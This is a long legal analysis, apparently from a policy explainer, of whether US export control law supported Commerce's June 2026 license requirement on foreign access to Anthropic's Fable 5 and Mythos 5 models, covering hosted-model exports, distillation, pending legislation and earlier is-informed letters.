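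Since 2022, BIS's control list has covered software designed to generate, deliver or command "intrusion software", and the technology for developing intrusion software. The entries exclude vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. If Fable 5 wrote a new exploit for a foreign attacker, its answer might well count as controlled technology. A list of weaknesses that a network defender passes to the software's maker probably would not. If Anthropic and its outside supporters are right, much of what the model produced for Amazon was defensive and concerned vulnerabilities that were already known. The EAR also exclude most published information.

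The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's order did not rest on this theory. The letter imposed the license requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning individual outputs or specifying any controlled item that the models could help someone build. The essay also argues that an order against all future answers restricts only potential access to technology, because an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

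These are good objections to the letter, but they leave much of the theory unrefuted. Rozenshtein published his article on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was working out what legal basis the department might have had. He also recognized that dangerous answers alone would not justify a ban on all foreign access. He wrote that Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails were too weak to keep those answers from getting out, and the two sides disagreed about that.

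The answers are also the only one of the four candidates under which the patch makes legal sense. Anthropic's new classifier changed which answers reached users but, as far as the public record shows, did not change the weights. If the weights or the model were the controlled item on June 12, that item was unchanged on June 30, when Lutnick lifted the requirement. If certain answers were the controlled technology, a classifier that blocked them would prevent the export. Mayer Brown offers a narrow reading of the letter along these lines, in which BIS addressed the models' offensive capabilities without claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. But a lawful order on this basis would have looked quite different. It would have named a class of answers and the controlled items they served, and Anthropic could have kept answering everything else.

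### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had tried once before to put AI models on the control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The letter E marks the technology part of the list, so BIS was treating the weights as technology. Mayer Brown notes that the rule did not settle whether a model as a whole is technology.

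The entry covered only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because foreign users could already download a model more powerful than those. The control would therefore have weakened as open-weight models improved.

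Sources disagree about what happened to the rule. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office. The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025, nearly four months after the inauguration, and cites a BIS press release of May 13. Mayer Brown refers only to a "non-enforcement policy".

In a May 2025 press release, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, told its staff not to enforce it, and said that a formal notice would follow in the Federal Register. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. Mayer Brown still described the policy as one of non-enforcement on June 30, 2026, which suggests that the formal repeal had not happened by then. The rule was therefore probably unenforced but still on the books when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. BIS made its announcement two days before companies had to start complying with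 most of the rule, so no developer ever needed a license for its weights under 4E091.

The department could have tried to revive the entry in June 2026, but that would have meant enforcing a rule that the same administration had condemned for having "stifled American innovation". Even full enforcement of the Diffusion Rule would not have forced a shutdown, because the rule controlled where the weights went, and Anthropic could have kept answering foreign prompts from servers in the United States.

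### A quick control that BIS published

BIS can also list a new item at short notice under category 0Y521, which is for items that the rest of the control list does not cover. The Y stands for a letter from A to E, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, Commerce needs the Defense and State Departments to agree that the item gives the United States at least "a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that there are foreign policy reasons to control it.

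On January 6, 2020, the agency used the category for certain AI software that analyzes geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a license for every destination except Canada. The entry covered only software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that is good at recognizing images. The software also had to let its user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, and even out differences in scale, color and rotation among them. It then had to train the network on the examples and use it to find the same kind of object in other images.

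The control could be imposed almost as quickly as one issued by letter. Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported that the agency wanted to control the software "immediately" and would accept comments afterward, until March 6. Officials would review license applications case by case, and the only license exception was for certain shipments by or to the US government.

A listing of this kind lasts one year. According to Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), BIS could extend it only if the government proposed that other countries adopt the same control. Otherwise the software would have to move to a permanent entry or drop to EAR99. BIS extended the listing in January 2021 through *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021), and again a year later through *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series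 Supplement* (2022).

Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models. Once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, BIS could publish a description, so that every developer would know where the threshold lies. BIS could have used the category against Anthropic alone, because its instructions for the table allow a description by model number. An entry for "Claude Fable 5" would have come with constraints that the June 12 letter avoided. It would have been public, needed the agreement of two other departments, and expired after a year unless BIS renewed it. BIS would also have had to classify the model as software (0D521) or technology (0E521).

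The 2020 control is good precedent for regulating AI software quickly, but not for withdrawing a product. It restricted shipments abroad of a program that companies could send to a customer. American users could keep the program, and its makers did not have to change it. Listing something in the table also does not make it an item, because the table is only for things already subject to the EAR.

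### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed a much more detailed list of what to control. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of its catalog of prohibited and restricted technology exports. MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

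DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft's controls on foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) target those that rank highest. A model's rank can fall whenever a competitor releases something better, whereas the amount of computing used to train it, which the American threshold measures, is known to the developer once training ends and never changes. Using a ranking would keep the control on the leading models but would also make a company's legal position depend on what its rivals do.

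Some entries depend on what the technology does. In an interview carried by the news site Ifeng (2026), a ministry spokesperson said China would prohibit exporting technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporters would need a license. The draft explicitly names these abilities, which are close to those at issue in the Amazon report. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data.

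The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, which normally means sending the weights, would count. A company could qualify for an automatic license if it put the model on its own cloud servers overseas or released the technology as open source. Serving a restricted model to foreigners through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it prompts, would not count as exporting the model's technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exclusion for APIs. The exclusion probably means that a Chinese company in Anthropic's position could have kept serving foreign users, although the spokesperson gave it only for restricted models and did not mention prohibited technologies.

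Effective immediately and until the revised catalog is in force, the announcement requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to first register the transaction with MOFCOM, stating the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports already under way, so a company halfway through delivering a model to a foreign customer must register even if it signed the contract months earlier.

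This is a much milder intervention than the June 12 letter in a transaction already under way. The exporter has to provide information, but the announcement does not require it to wait for permission. But MOFCOM reserved the power to require registration in other situations "by notice", which is a little like the American power to send an is-informed letter. Comments on the draft closed on November 15. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalog by early December, and the registration duty continues until they do.

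## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Even if Fable 5 was an item that BIS could control, Lutnick's letter required a license only to export, reexport or transfer it. Nearly everyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June had been using it as a hosted model. If answering their prompts was not an export, Anthropic needed no license to continue, and the letter gave it no legal reason to cut off their access.

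### Export and release

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives the word "export" two meanings that could apply to an AI model. One is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The other is the deemed export, which is the release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Deemed exports expressly exclude object code, so a firm in Boston can give a foreign employee a compiled copy of a controlled program without a license, even if it would need one to send the same copy to her home country.

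BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines release separately. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when people exchange it orally or in writing, in the United States or abroad. An engineer who explains a controlled process over the phone has therefore released it. A license may also be necessary for any act that causes a release through "access information", such as a password. A password to the server that holds Fable 5's weights would let someone copy them, while a customer's login only lets her put questions to the model.

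The legal test therefore depends on where the user is, even though both a user in Paris and a foreign student in Boston receive only the text of an answer. For the user in Paris, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the United States. For the student in Boston, Commerce has to show that Anthropic revealed technology or source code to the student.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

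BIS has addressed cloud services in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to facts that a company has described. The first company asked about renting out computing power over the internet for customers to store data or run programs. BIS (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that the provider does not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for everyone because it could not check its customers' nationality.

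The opinion had limits. A provider that sends its customers controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, is exporting them. A provider also needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, because a separate rule covers services by Americans even when nothing is exported. Such a rule could stop Anthropic from knowingly helping a foreign weapons program without anyone having to decide whether a prompt is an export, but it would not justify cutting off a student or a tourist.

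In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licenses for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). The lawyer DeButts (2014), who summarized all three opinions, explained that the provider is not the exporter when a user transfers software or technology through the service. That reasoning is less useful to Anthropic's foreign engineers, because an engineer who works on Fable 5's weights is handling her employer's own technology, whereas a cloud administrator may come across technology that belongs to customers.

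The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to a hosted model. A company wanted to offer an online store whose customers would use programs on a server without downloading them. BIS concluded that when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, "there is no export of software". Even foreign governments that would have needed a license to receive certain encryption programs could use them on a server in the United States without one. A person who sends Fable 5 a prompt and receives an answer is doing much the same thing.

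BIS left one opening in the 2014 opinion, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context". It didn't say which technology it meant, though the manuals and instructions mentioned in 2009 are likely examples. Commerce could argue that a model is technology, so the opinion doesn't settle the matter. But it would still have to identify technology that reached the user, and the weights stay on the server.

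Commerce could also point out that BIS based its opinions on particular facts and warned in 2009 that any departure from them might change a company's obligations. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model itself and screens prompts with its own classifiers. That difference might justify holding Anthropic responsible for its model's output, but it does not mean that users receive the model.

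BIS has not withdrawn any of the three opinions. Its public list, *Advisory Opinions*, still included them in August 2026, two months after the letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on them. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the working rule was that a company could let people abroad use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, software license key or controlled technology.

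### Potential access

BIS rewrote its definitions of "export", "release" and "technology" in its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable quotes the agency's explanations that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. For example, a foreign technician may have a key to a cabinet of controlled drawings, but there is no release until she opens the cabinet and learns something from the drawings.

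Fable 5's users had less access than the technician. They could have obtained the model's weights, source code or design details only by breaking into Anthropic's servers. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology. It concludes that if there was no release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

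### Distillation

The best argument for treating access as a release is that people can use a model's answers to copy its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, records the answers, and trains another model to give similar answers. The new model has different weights but may be able to do many of the same things. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models in this way. Commerce could argue that an adversary who can distill Fable 5 has received what export controls exist to protect, even though the weights were never transferred.

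The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with an analogy to object code. BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that if a foreign employee can have the complete program despite the risk that she will reverse engineer it, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot conversation a release.

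The analogy is good but applies only inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export. That export occurs because the program itself leaves the country, whether or not anyone can reverse engineer it, but a user in Paris never gets a copy of Fable 5. Commerce might also object that BIS wrote an exclusion for object code and has never written one for AI models. But the exclusion matters only for someone who receives the object code, and Fable 5's users don't.

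Commerce's better reply is that reverse engineering and distillation produce different things. Someone who reverse engineers object code can already run the program and mainly learns how it works, while someone who distills a model gains an ability she can keep using after the provider closes her account. For national security, that lasting ability may matter more than whether she ever saw the original weights. This is a good reason for Congress or BIS to write a rule about distillation, but the existing definition of release concerns revealing technology or source code, and a successful imitation may reveal neither.

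Even if Commerce won this argument, distillation would justify a much narrower order. Training another model takes a very large number of answers, so a license requirement could be limited to bulk collection or named laboratories and exclude ordinary uses, such as asking Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet. Distillation also does not explain why Lutnick lifted the requirement after Anthropic added a classifier, since foreign laboratories could still collect Fable 5's answers on other subjects.

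Commerce might also look to the Treasury's sanctions. The essay notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the government can restrict a hosted service under the right law. But the Treasury acts under an emergency-powers statute that covers many kinds of transactions, whereas the letter to Anthropic depended on the meaning of "export" in a different statute and its regulations.

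### Did the letter restrict chatbots at all?

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Lutnick's letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and any "release of the model" to a foreign national. Mayer Brown infers that Commerce was treating remote access as a release. Anthropic also understood the letter as an order to cut off foreign users.

Bloomberg cited a former Commerce Department adviser who said the letter might not have restricted chatbot access at all. The published wording makes this plausible. The EAR define every kind of transaction for which Lutnick required a license, and in the published passages he did not list answering a prompt as one of them. If the terms have their ordinary regulatory meaning, Anthropic needed a license to send the weights abroad or show them to foreign engineers, but could have kept serving Fable 5 to the public.

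Commerce clearly intended more than that, if Lutnick did tell Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline. The department also seems to have thought it had restricted access, because its letter of June 26 exempted the foreign employees of the trusted partners that were to use Mythos 5. Those employees presumably used the model without receiving its weights, so on the adviser's reading most of them would not have needed an exemption.

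If the regulations do not treat a service as an export, an official's intention cannot make it one. But Anthropic was under threat of criminal penalties that Friday evening and had little reason to rely on that argument to leave Fable 5 online overnight. The adviser's reading would have been much more useful as a defense in court.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House voted to give BIS the power it would need over hosted services. The bill passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). It would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote access as a separate category, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

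The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection to access a controlled item from a different location. The definition covers only items whose use the Secretary of Commerce has determined could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS could require licenses for such access, and penalties would apply to those who provide it illegally. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

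Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the bill's definition as covering goods, software and technology, although most of the House debate was about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. A hosted model would probably be covered, provided that it counts as an item. Representative Michael Baumgartner said in the debate that the bill was aimed at people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the text applies to any foreign person. It could also cover the student in Boston if the server were in Virginia. Anthropic would still have had trouble telling its foreign users from its American ones, and the bill's definition includes access on a "negligent" basis.

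The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it there in June. On June 25, almost two weeks after Lutnick's letter, the advocacy group FDD Action urged support for the bill and its Senate companion in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate does not appear to have acted on the bill since, and it will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

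Mayer Brown infers from the bill that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority to control remote access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that as the law stands, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. Commerce could use Amo's wording to argue that the bill would only spell out a power the department already has.

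American courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law, and a House vote in 2026 does not show what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. The vote is better evidence of how people understood the law just before the dispute. BIS had told companies for 17 years that cloud services were not exports, companies had planned accordingly, and the House voted overwhelmingly to close what its members called a loophole. Commerce can argue that this shared understanding was wrong, but it would need a stronger basis in the regulations than anyone has yet identified.

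### The November rule on advanced chips

BIS restricted one kind of remote access without waiting for the Senate. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS cited ECRA as its authority for skipping the usual advance notice and comment.

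Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to customers headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places, and it applies wherever the data center is. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators must add up the computing power of linked data centers that work as one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

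The legal theory is conservative, and BIS called the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency regulates the movement of the chips, and what the data center does with them is their end use. It did not have to decide that a Chinese company renting time on a server in Malaysia receives an export, because the chips themselves had to be exported to Malaysia. A license may also be necessary if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, because under the rule this change of use may count as a transfer of the chips within the country.

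This approach had a precedent. When BIS wrote its 2009 opinion, a license exception for exporting powerful computers barred nationals of five countries from using those machines, even over a network. BIS regarded cloud computing as a service outside its rules, but it kept that condition on individual computers. It dropped the condition only where many machines worked together and nobody could tell which one a customer was using. The new rule avoids this difficulty by measuring the total computing power a data center supplies.

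The rule is more aggressive toward data centers that were already serving these customers. They have 90 days to get a license to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable". The penalty BIS mentions, losing access to future chips, is a strong threat to a data center but would matter much less to a company whose only product is software.

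Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor the law firms' accounts mention a license requirement for prompting a model hosted in the United States. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule's subject as remote access to chips and servers. A Chinese company that bought enormous quantities of answers from a model running abroad might conceivably count as receiving computing power indirectly, but ordinary chatbot use falls far below that level. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule substantially narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn BIS's earlier position.

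The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. That entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The new rule came five months after his letter and dealt with remote access, but BIS did not use it to set a general rule on access to AI models. Commerce may still believe that a prompt can be an export, but it based its public rules for the whole industry on the chips.

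### Five cases

Suppose Anthropic receives the June 12 letter again and knows everyone's location and immigration status. On a broad reading, letting someone use the model counts as exporting or releasing it. On a narrow reading, the letter covers only the weights, source code and other technology that Anthropic sends or reveals. Both readings assume that the weights are technology.

| Person or place | What Anthropic provides | License needed on the broad reading? | License needed on the narrow reading? |
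|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco, on a work visa | The model weights | Yes, as a deemed export to Canada | Yes, for the same reason |
| Chatbot user in Paris | Answers to prompts | Yes, as an export to France | No |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | Answers to prompts | No | No |
| Foreign student in Boston, on a student visa | Answers to prompts | Yes, as a deemed export to the student's home country | No |
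| Data center abroad | A new copy of the weights | Yes, as an export to that country | Yes, for the same reason |

The readings differ only for the users in Paris and Boston, but most of the foreign public is in the same position as one of those users. Commerce therefore needs the broad reading to cut off chatbot users.

On the broad reading, Anthropic needs a license to serve the user in Paris even if she is an American on vacation. Commerce has a weaker argument for requiring one for the foreign student in Boston, because the deemed-export rule may not apply to a model that runs as object code. If it doesn't, Anthropic could serve the student but not the American in Paris, which would be an odd result for an order meant to keep a model from foreign intelligence services.

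The engineer needs a license under both readings because she can inspect and copy the weights. Her Canadian citizenship makes no difference because the letter applied to every foreign person. A colleague who is also on a work visa but only uses the chatbot would be in the same position as the student.

Anthropic exports the weights when it sends them to a data center abroad, even if an American company owns the building and only Americans work there. The rule is less clear for a copy that was already abroad on June 12. The letter also covered reexports and in-country transfers, so Anthropic would have needed a license to move that copy to another country or give it to someone else. On the narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept using the copy where it was to answer prompts.

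The permanent resident in Ohio did not need a license under either reading, but she still lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not distinguish her from the student in Boston.

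## Whether one letter can bind one company

Even if Fable 5 was an item BIS could control and answering a foreign user's prompt was an export, Anthropic needed no license to serve those users on the morning of June 12. By that evening, Commerce had imposed a worldwide license requirement through an is-informed letter, relying on the EAR's military-intelligence rule, section 744.22(b), and ECRA's emerging-technology power, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1).

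### How an is-informed letter works

ECRA directs the Secretary of Commerce to set up ways of informing people that they need a license to export, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation. Commerce may therefore bind one company without binding its competitors, even if that company has done nothing wrong.

The military-intelligence rule uses only the phrase "BIS may inform you" and names no official, so Lutnick, who oversees BIS, could sign the letter himself. But the U.S. Code directs the Commerce Secretary to exercise his powers under this part of the act "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global reported. His best argument is that Congress required consultation about the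 "processes" for sending notices, not about each notice.

BIS needs a reason that the relevant rule recognizes. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the reason is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to certain foreign military-intelligence organizations or be used in certain work for them. The rule does not define "unacceptable", set a standard of evidence or require BIS to explain its finding to the recipient. In guidance for exporters, BIS (2024) wrote that each letter specifies what it covers, how the agency will review license applications and how to submit them.

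A letter can take effect as soon as the company receives it. Rozenshtein notes that BIS uses letters to avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before acting. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from that procedure anyway. The government can also argue that the rulemaking has already happened, because BIS's public rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) created the military-intelligence controls, and a letter only applies them to one company. This argument is good as long as the letter stays within the rule.

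The rule doesn't make letters expire. Lutnick's ran "until further notice", and it lasted until he chose to end it. According to Axios, the June 26 exemption followed a review of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that an item reaches a forbidden user. Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models. Officially, he lifted the requirement because foreign intelligence services had become less likely to benefit from the models, and the patch mattered only because it reduced that risk.

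In the meantime Anthropic could have applied for a license, but its chances would have been poor. BIS reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a "presumption of denial", and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic presumably had no such information about an ordinary customer in Paris. It had much more to gain from persuading Lutnick to withdraw the letter.

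BIS also has milder kinds of notice. In a "Project Guardian" request, it asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or for inquiries about a particular item, hold any matching order, and call the local enforcement office. In a "red flag" letter, it warns that an existing customer may have passed goods on illegally, and the company must resolve the suspicion before filling another order. If officials were worried about the China-linked group they suspected of using Mythos, they could have named it to Anthropic in a Project Guardian request, but neither kind of notice would have taken Fable 5 offline.

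### The military-intelligence rule

Even without a letter, the rule prohibits an exporter from knowingly supplying military intelligence organizations in certain countries. It names organizations in ten countries, including Russia's GRU, the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. A letter adds a license requirement for exports the company has no reason to think are going to any of these organizations.

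The definitions are narrow. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. China's Ministry of State Security falls outside the definition because it is a civilian agency, and BIS deals with such agencies in a separate rule. A "military-intelligence end use" means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military-intelligence end user. A GRU officer who used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's computers would be covered because he works for a military-intelligence end user, even if the break-in was not a military-intelligence end use.

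Lutnick's requirement applied to all foreign nationals, from Russian military-intelligence officers to Canadian accountants. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this rule an odd basis for such a broad order and points out that Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent".

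The government has a better answer to this than its critics allow. The list of countries limits which intelligence services BIS may consider, but it doesn't limit the export's destination. The rule covers "diversion" and applies to those services "wherever located". BIS could therefore require a license for chips going to Malaysia if it thought that someone there would pass them to the Chinese military. Diversion is much easier with a hosted model than with chips, because an intelligence officer in Moscow needs only an account that appears to belong to someone in Paris. A ban limited to ten countries would have done little to stop him. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record.

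The word "specific" is harder for the government to explain. The rule lets BIS require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers", and the 2024 guidance describes letters as covering "specific items going to specific entities or destinations". Lutnick named two items, but his letter applied to every destination and every foreign person. He could argue that naming the models was specific enough when the threat could come from any account. But on that reading, BIS could stop all exports of any product that a foreign intelligence officer might buy under a false name, including most commercial software.

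The diversion argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could check the identity of an engineer in its San Francisco office, and Lutnick exempted such employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Commerce can reply that it had to act before it had time to distinguish between groups. That might justify a very broad letter for a few days, but not one that applies "until further notice".

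### The emerging-technology section

The part of ECRA that Lutnick cited isn't limited to listed countries, so it suits a worldwide requirement better, but Congress attached more steps to it. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the President to set up and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. The agencies must draw on both public and classified information and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

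The Secretary then controls the technology identified through this process, which subsection (a) sets out. He may do so by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". He must consider the technology's potential uses and users and the lists of countries to which the United States already restricts exports.

Read naturally, these provisions let Commerce act by letter before BIS has written a full regulation for a technology, but only after the agencies have identified that technology. A month after ECRA became law, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) similarly described the section as effectively requiring an interagency, "regular order" process for identifying and controlling these technologies.

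Commerce's best reply is that this reading makes interim controls almost useless, because a government that has time to consult the public seldom needs to act immediately. It might add that the consultation has already taken place, since BIS asked for public comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But BIS was asking how to identify such technologies, and its list ranged from speech processing to computer vision. If that counted as identification, a Secretary could control almost any AI product by letter.

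Under the same section, Commerce does not have to require a license for the sale of a finished item that a company generally makes available to its customers. Lutnick could still choose to require one, but the exception suggests that Congress was thinking more about unpublished know-how than about products already on sale to the public.

Kessler's testimony makes this ground harder to defend. The military-intelligence rule may allow Commerce to act without interagency review, but for emerging technologies, the interagency process determines what the Secretary may control. Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covers these models, section 4817 does not support the letter.

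The department also cannot combine parts of the two provisions to justify the June 12 letter, which was both fast and worldwide. To be lawful, the letter has to satisfy every condition of at least one of them. The military-intelligence rule allows a fast, private letter but requires a link to particular foreign organizations, while the emerging-technology section covers the whole world but requires an interagency process. The letter has a better chance under the military-intelligence rule, if "specific" is read generously.

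### The House members' questions

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu had already raised most of these problems in a June 18 letter to Lutnick. They asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, and the closest it has come is Kessler's July 14 testimony.

The members asked Lutnick to confirm his legal authority and to say whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process. Their letter, as published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, cites the wrong paragraph for that process. Bloomberg's publication of the June 12 letter largely answered the question about authority. Kessler answered the one about interagency review but doesn't seem to have addressed public notice.

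They also asked for the factual basis of the "unacceptable risk", the technical evaluations behind it and the names of those who took part in the evaluations. The military-intelligence rule itself requires only one item on their list, the finding of risk. Neither Kessler nor CAISI has published an assessment of how foreign military intelligence might have obtained or used Fable 5.

The fifth question was whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. The policy strategist Hoefer (2026) explains why this matters in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Under what he calls an incremental-risk approach, a government controls a model only if it lets an adversary do materially more than other available tools do. A capability-based approach requires only that the model have a dangerous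 ability. Anthropic relies on the incremental approach when it argues in its defense that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Hoefer thinks the capability-based approach deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a government cannot take back an ability that has already spread. He also warns that it could cover nearly every frontier model, and that agencies may drift toward it simply because it is easier to administer.

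Of the two provisions Lutnick cited, only the emerging-technology section requires the agencies to consider foreign development and whether a control would work, which is close to an incremental-risk test. Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS could lawfully find an unacceptable risk in Fable 5 even if a Chinese officer could get similar help from a free downloadable model, though such a control might achieve very little.

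The members asked how officials had treated Anthropic before the letter, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. BIS can issue a valid letter under the military-intelligence rule without answering any of these questions. The letters of June 26 and June 30 showed that Lutnick was making the decisions, but he never published his criteria.

The members asked whether other AI developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether any general control would go through rulemaking. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether there would be public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said, "I think that's going to happen." At the same hearing, the committee's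 senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. BIS's November rule on advanced chips did not address when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Earlier letters to chip and software companies

BIS had been sending such letters to technology companies for years, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. Just Security writes that letters about chips and chipmaking equipment have often come before broader public restrictions.

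The closest precedents are the letters sent in August 2022 to Nvidia and AMD, which design chips that run AI models, and in May 2025 to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell most of the world's chip-design software. The companies disclosed the main terms in securities filings and public statements.

| Recipients | Item | Where the requirement applied | Stated risk | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
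| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | Advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 | China and, for Nvidia at least, Russia | Military use or users in those countries, according to Nvidia | Six weeks before a public rule | BIS wrote controls on advanced chips into the EAR in October 2022 |
| Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, May 2025 | Chip-design software and related technology | China, and Chinese military users anywhere | Chinese military use, as far as the companies' descriptions show | About 40 days, or 34 for Synopsys | BIS withdrew the requirement on July 2, 2025 |
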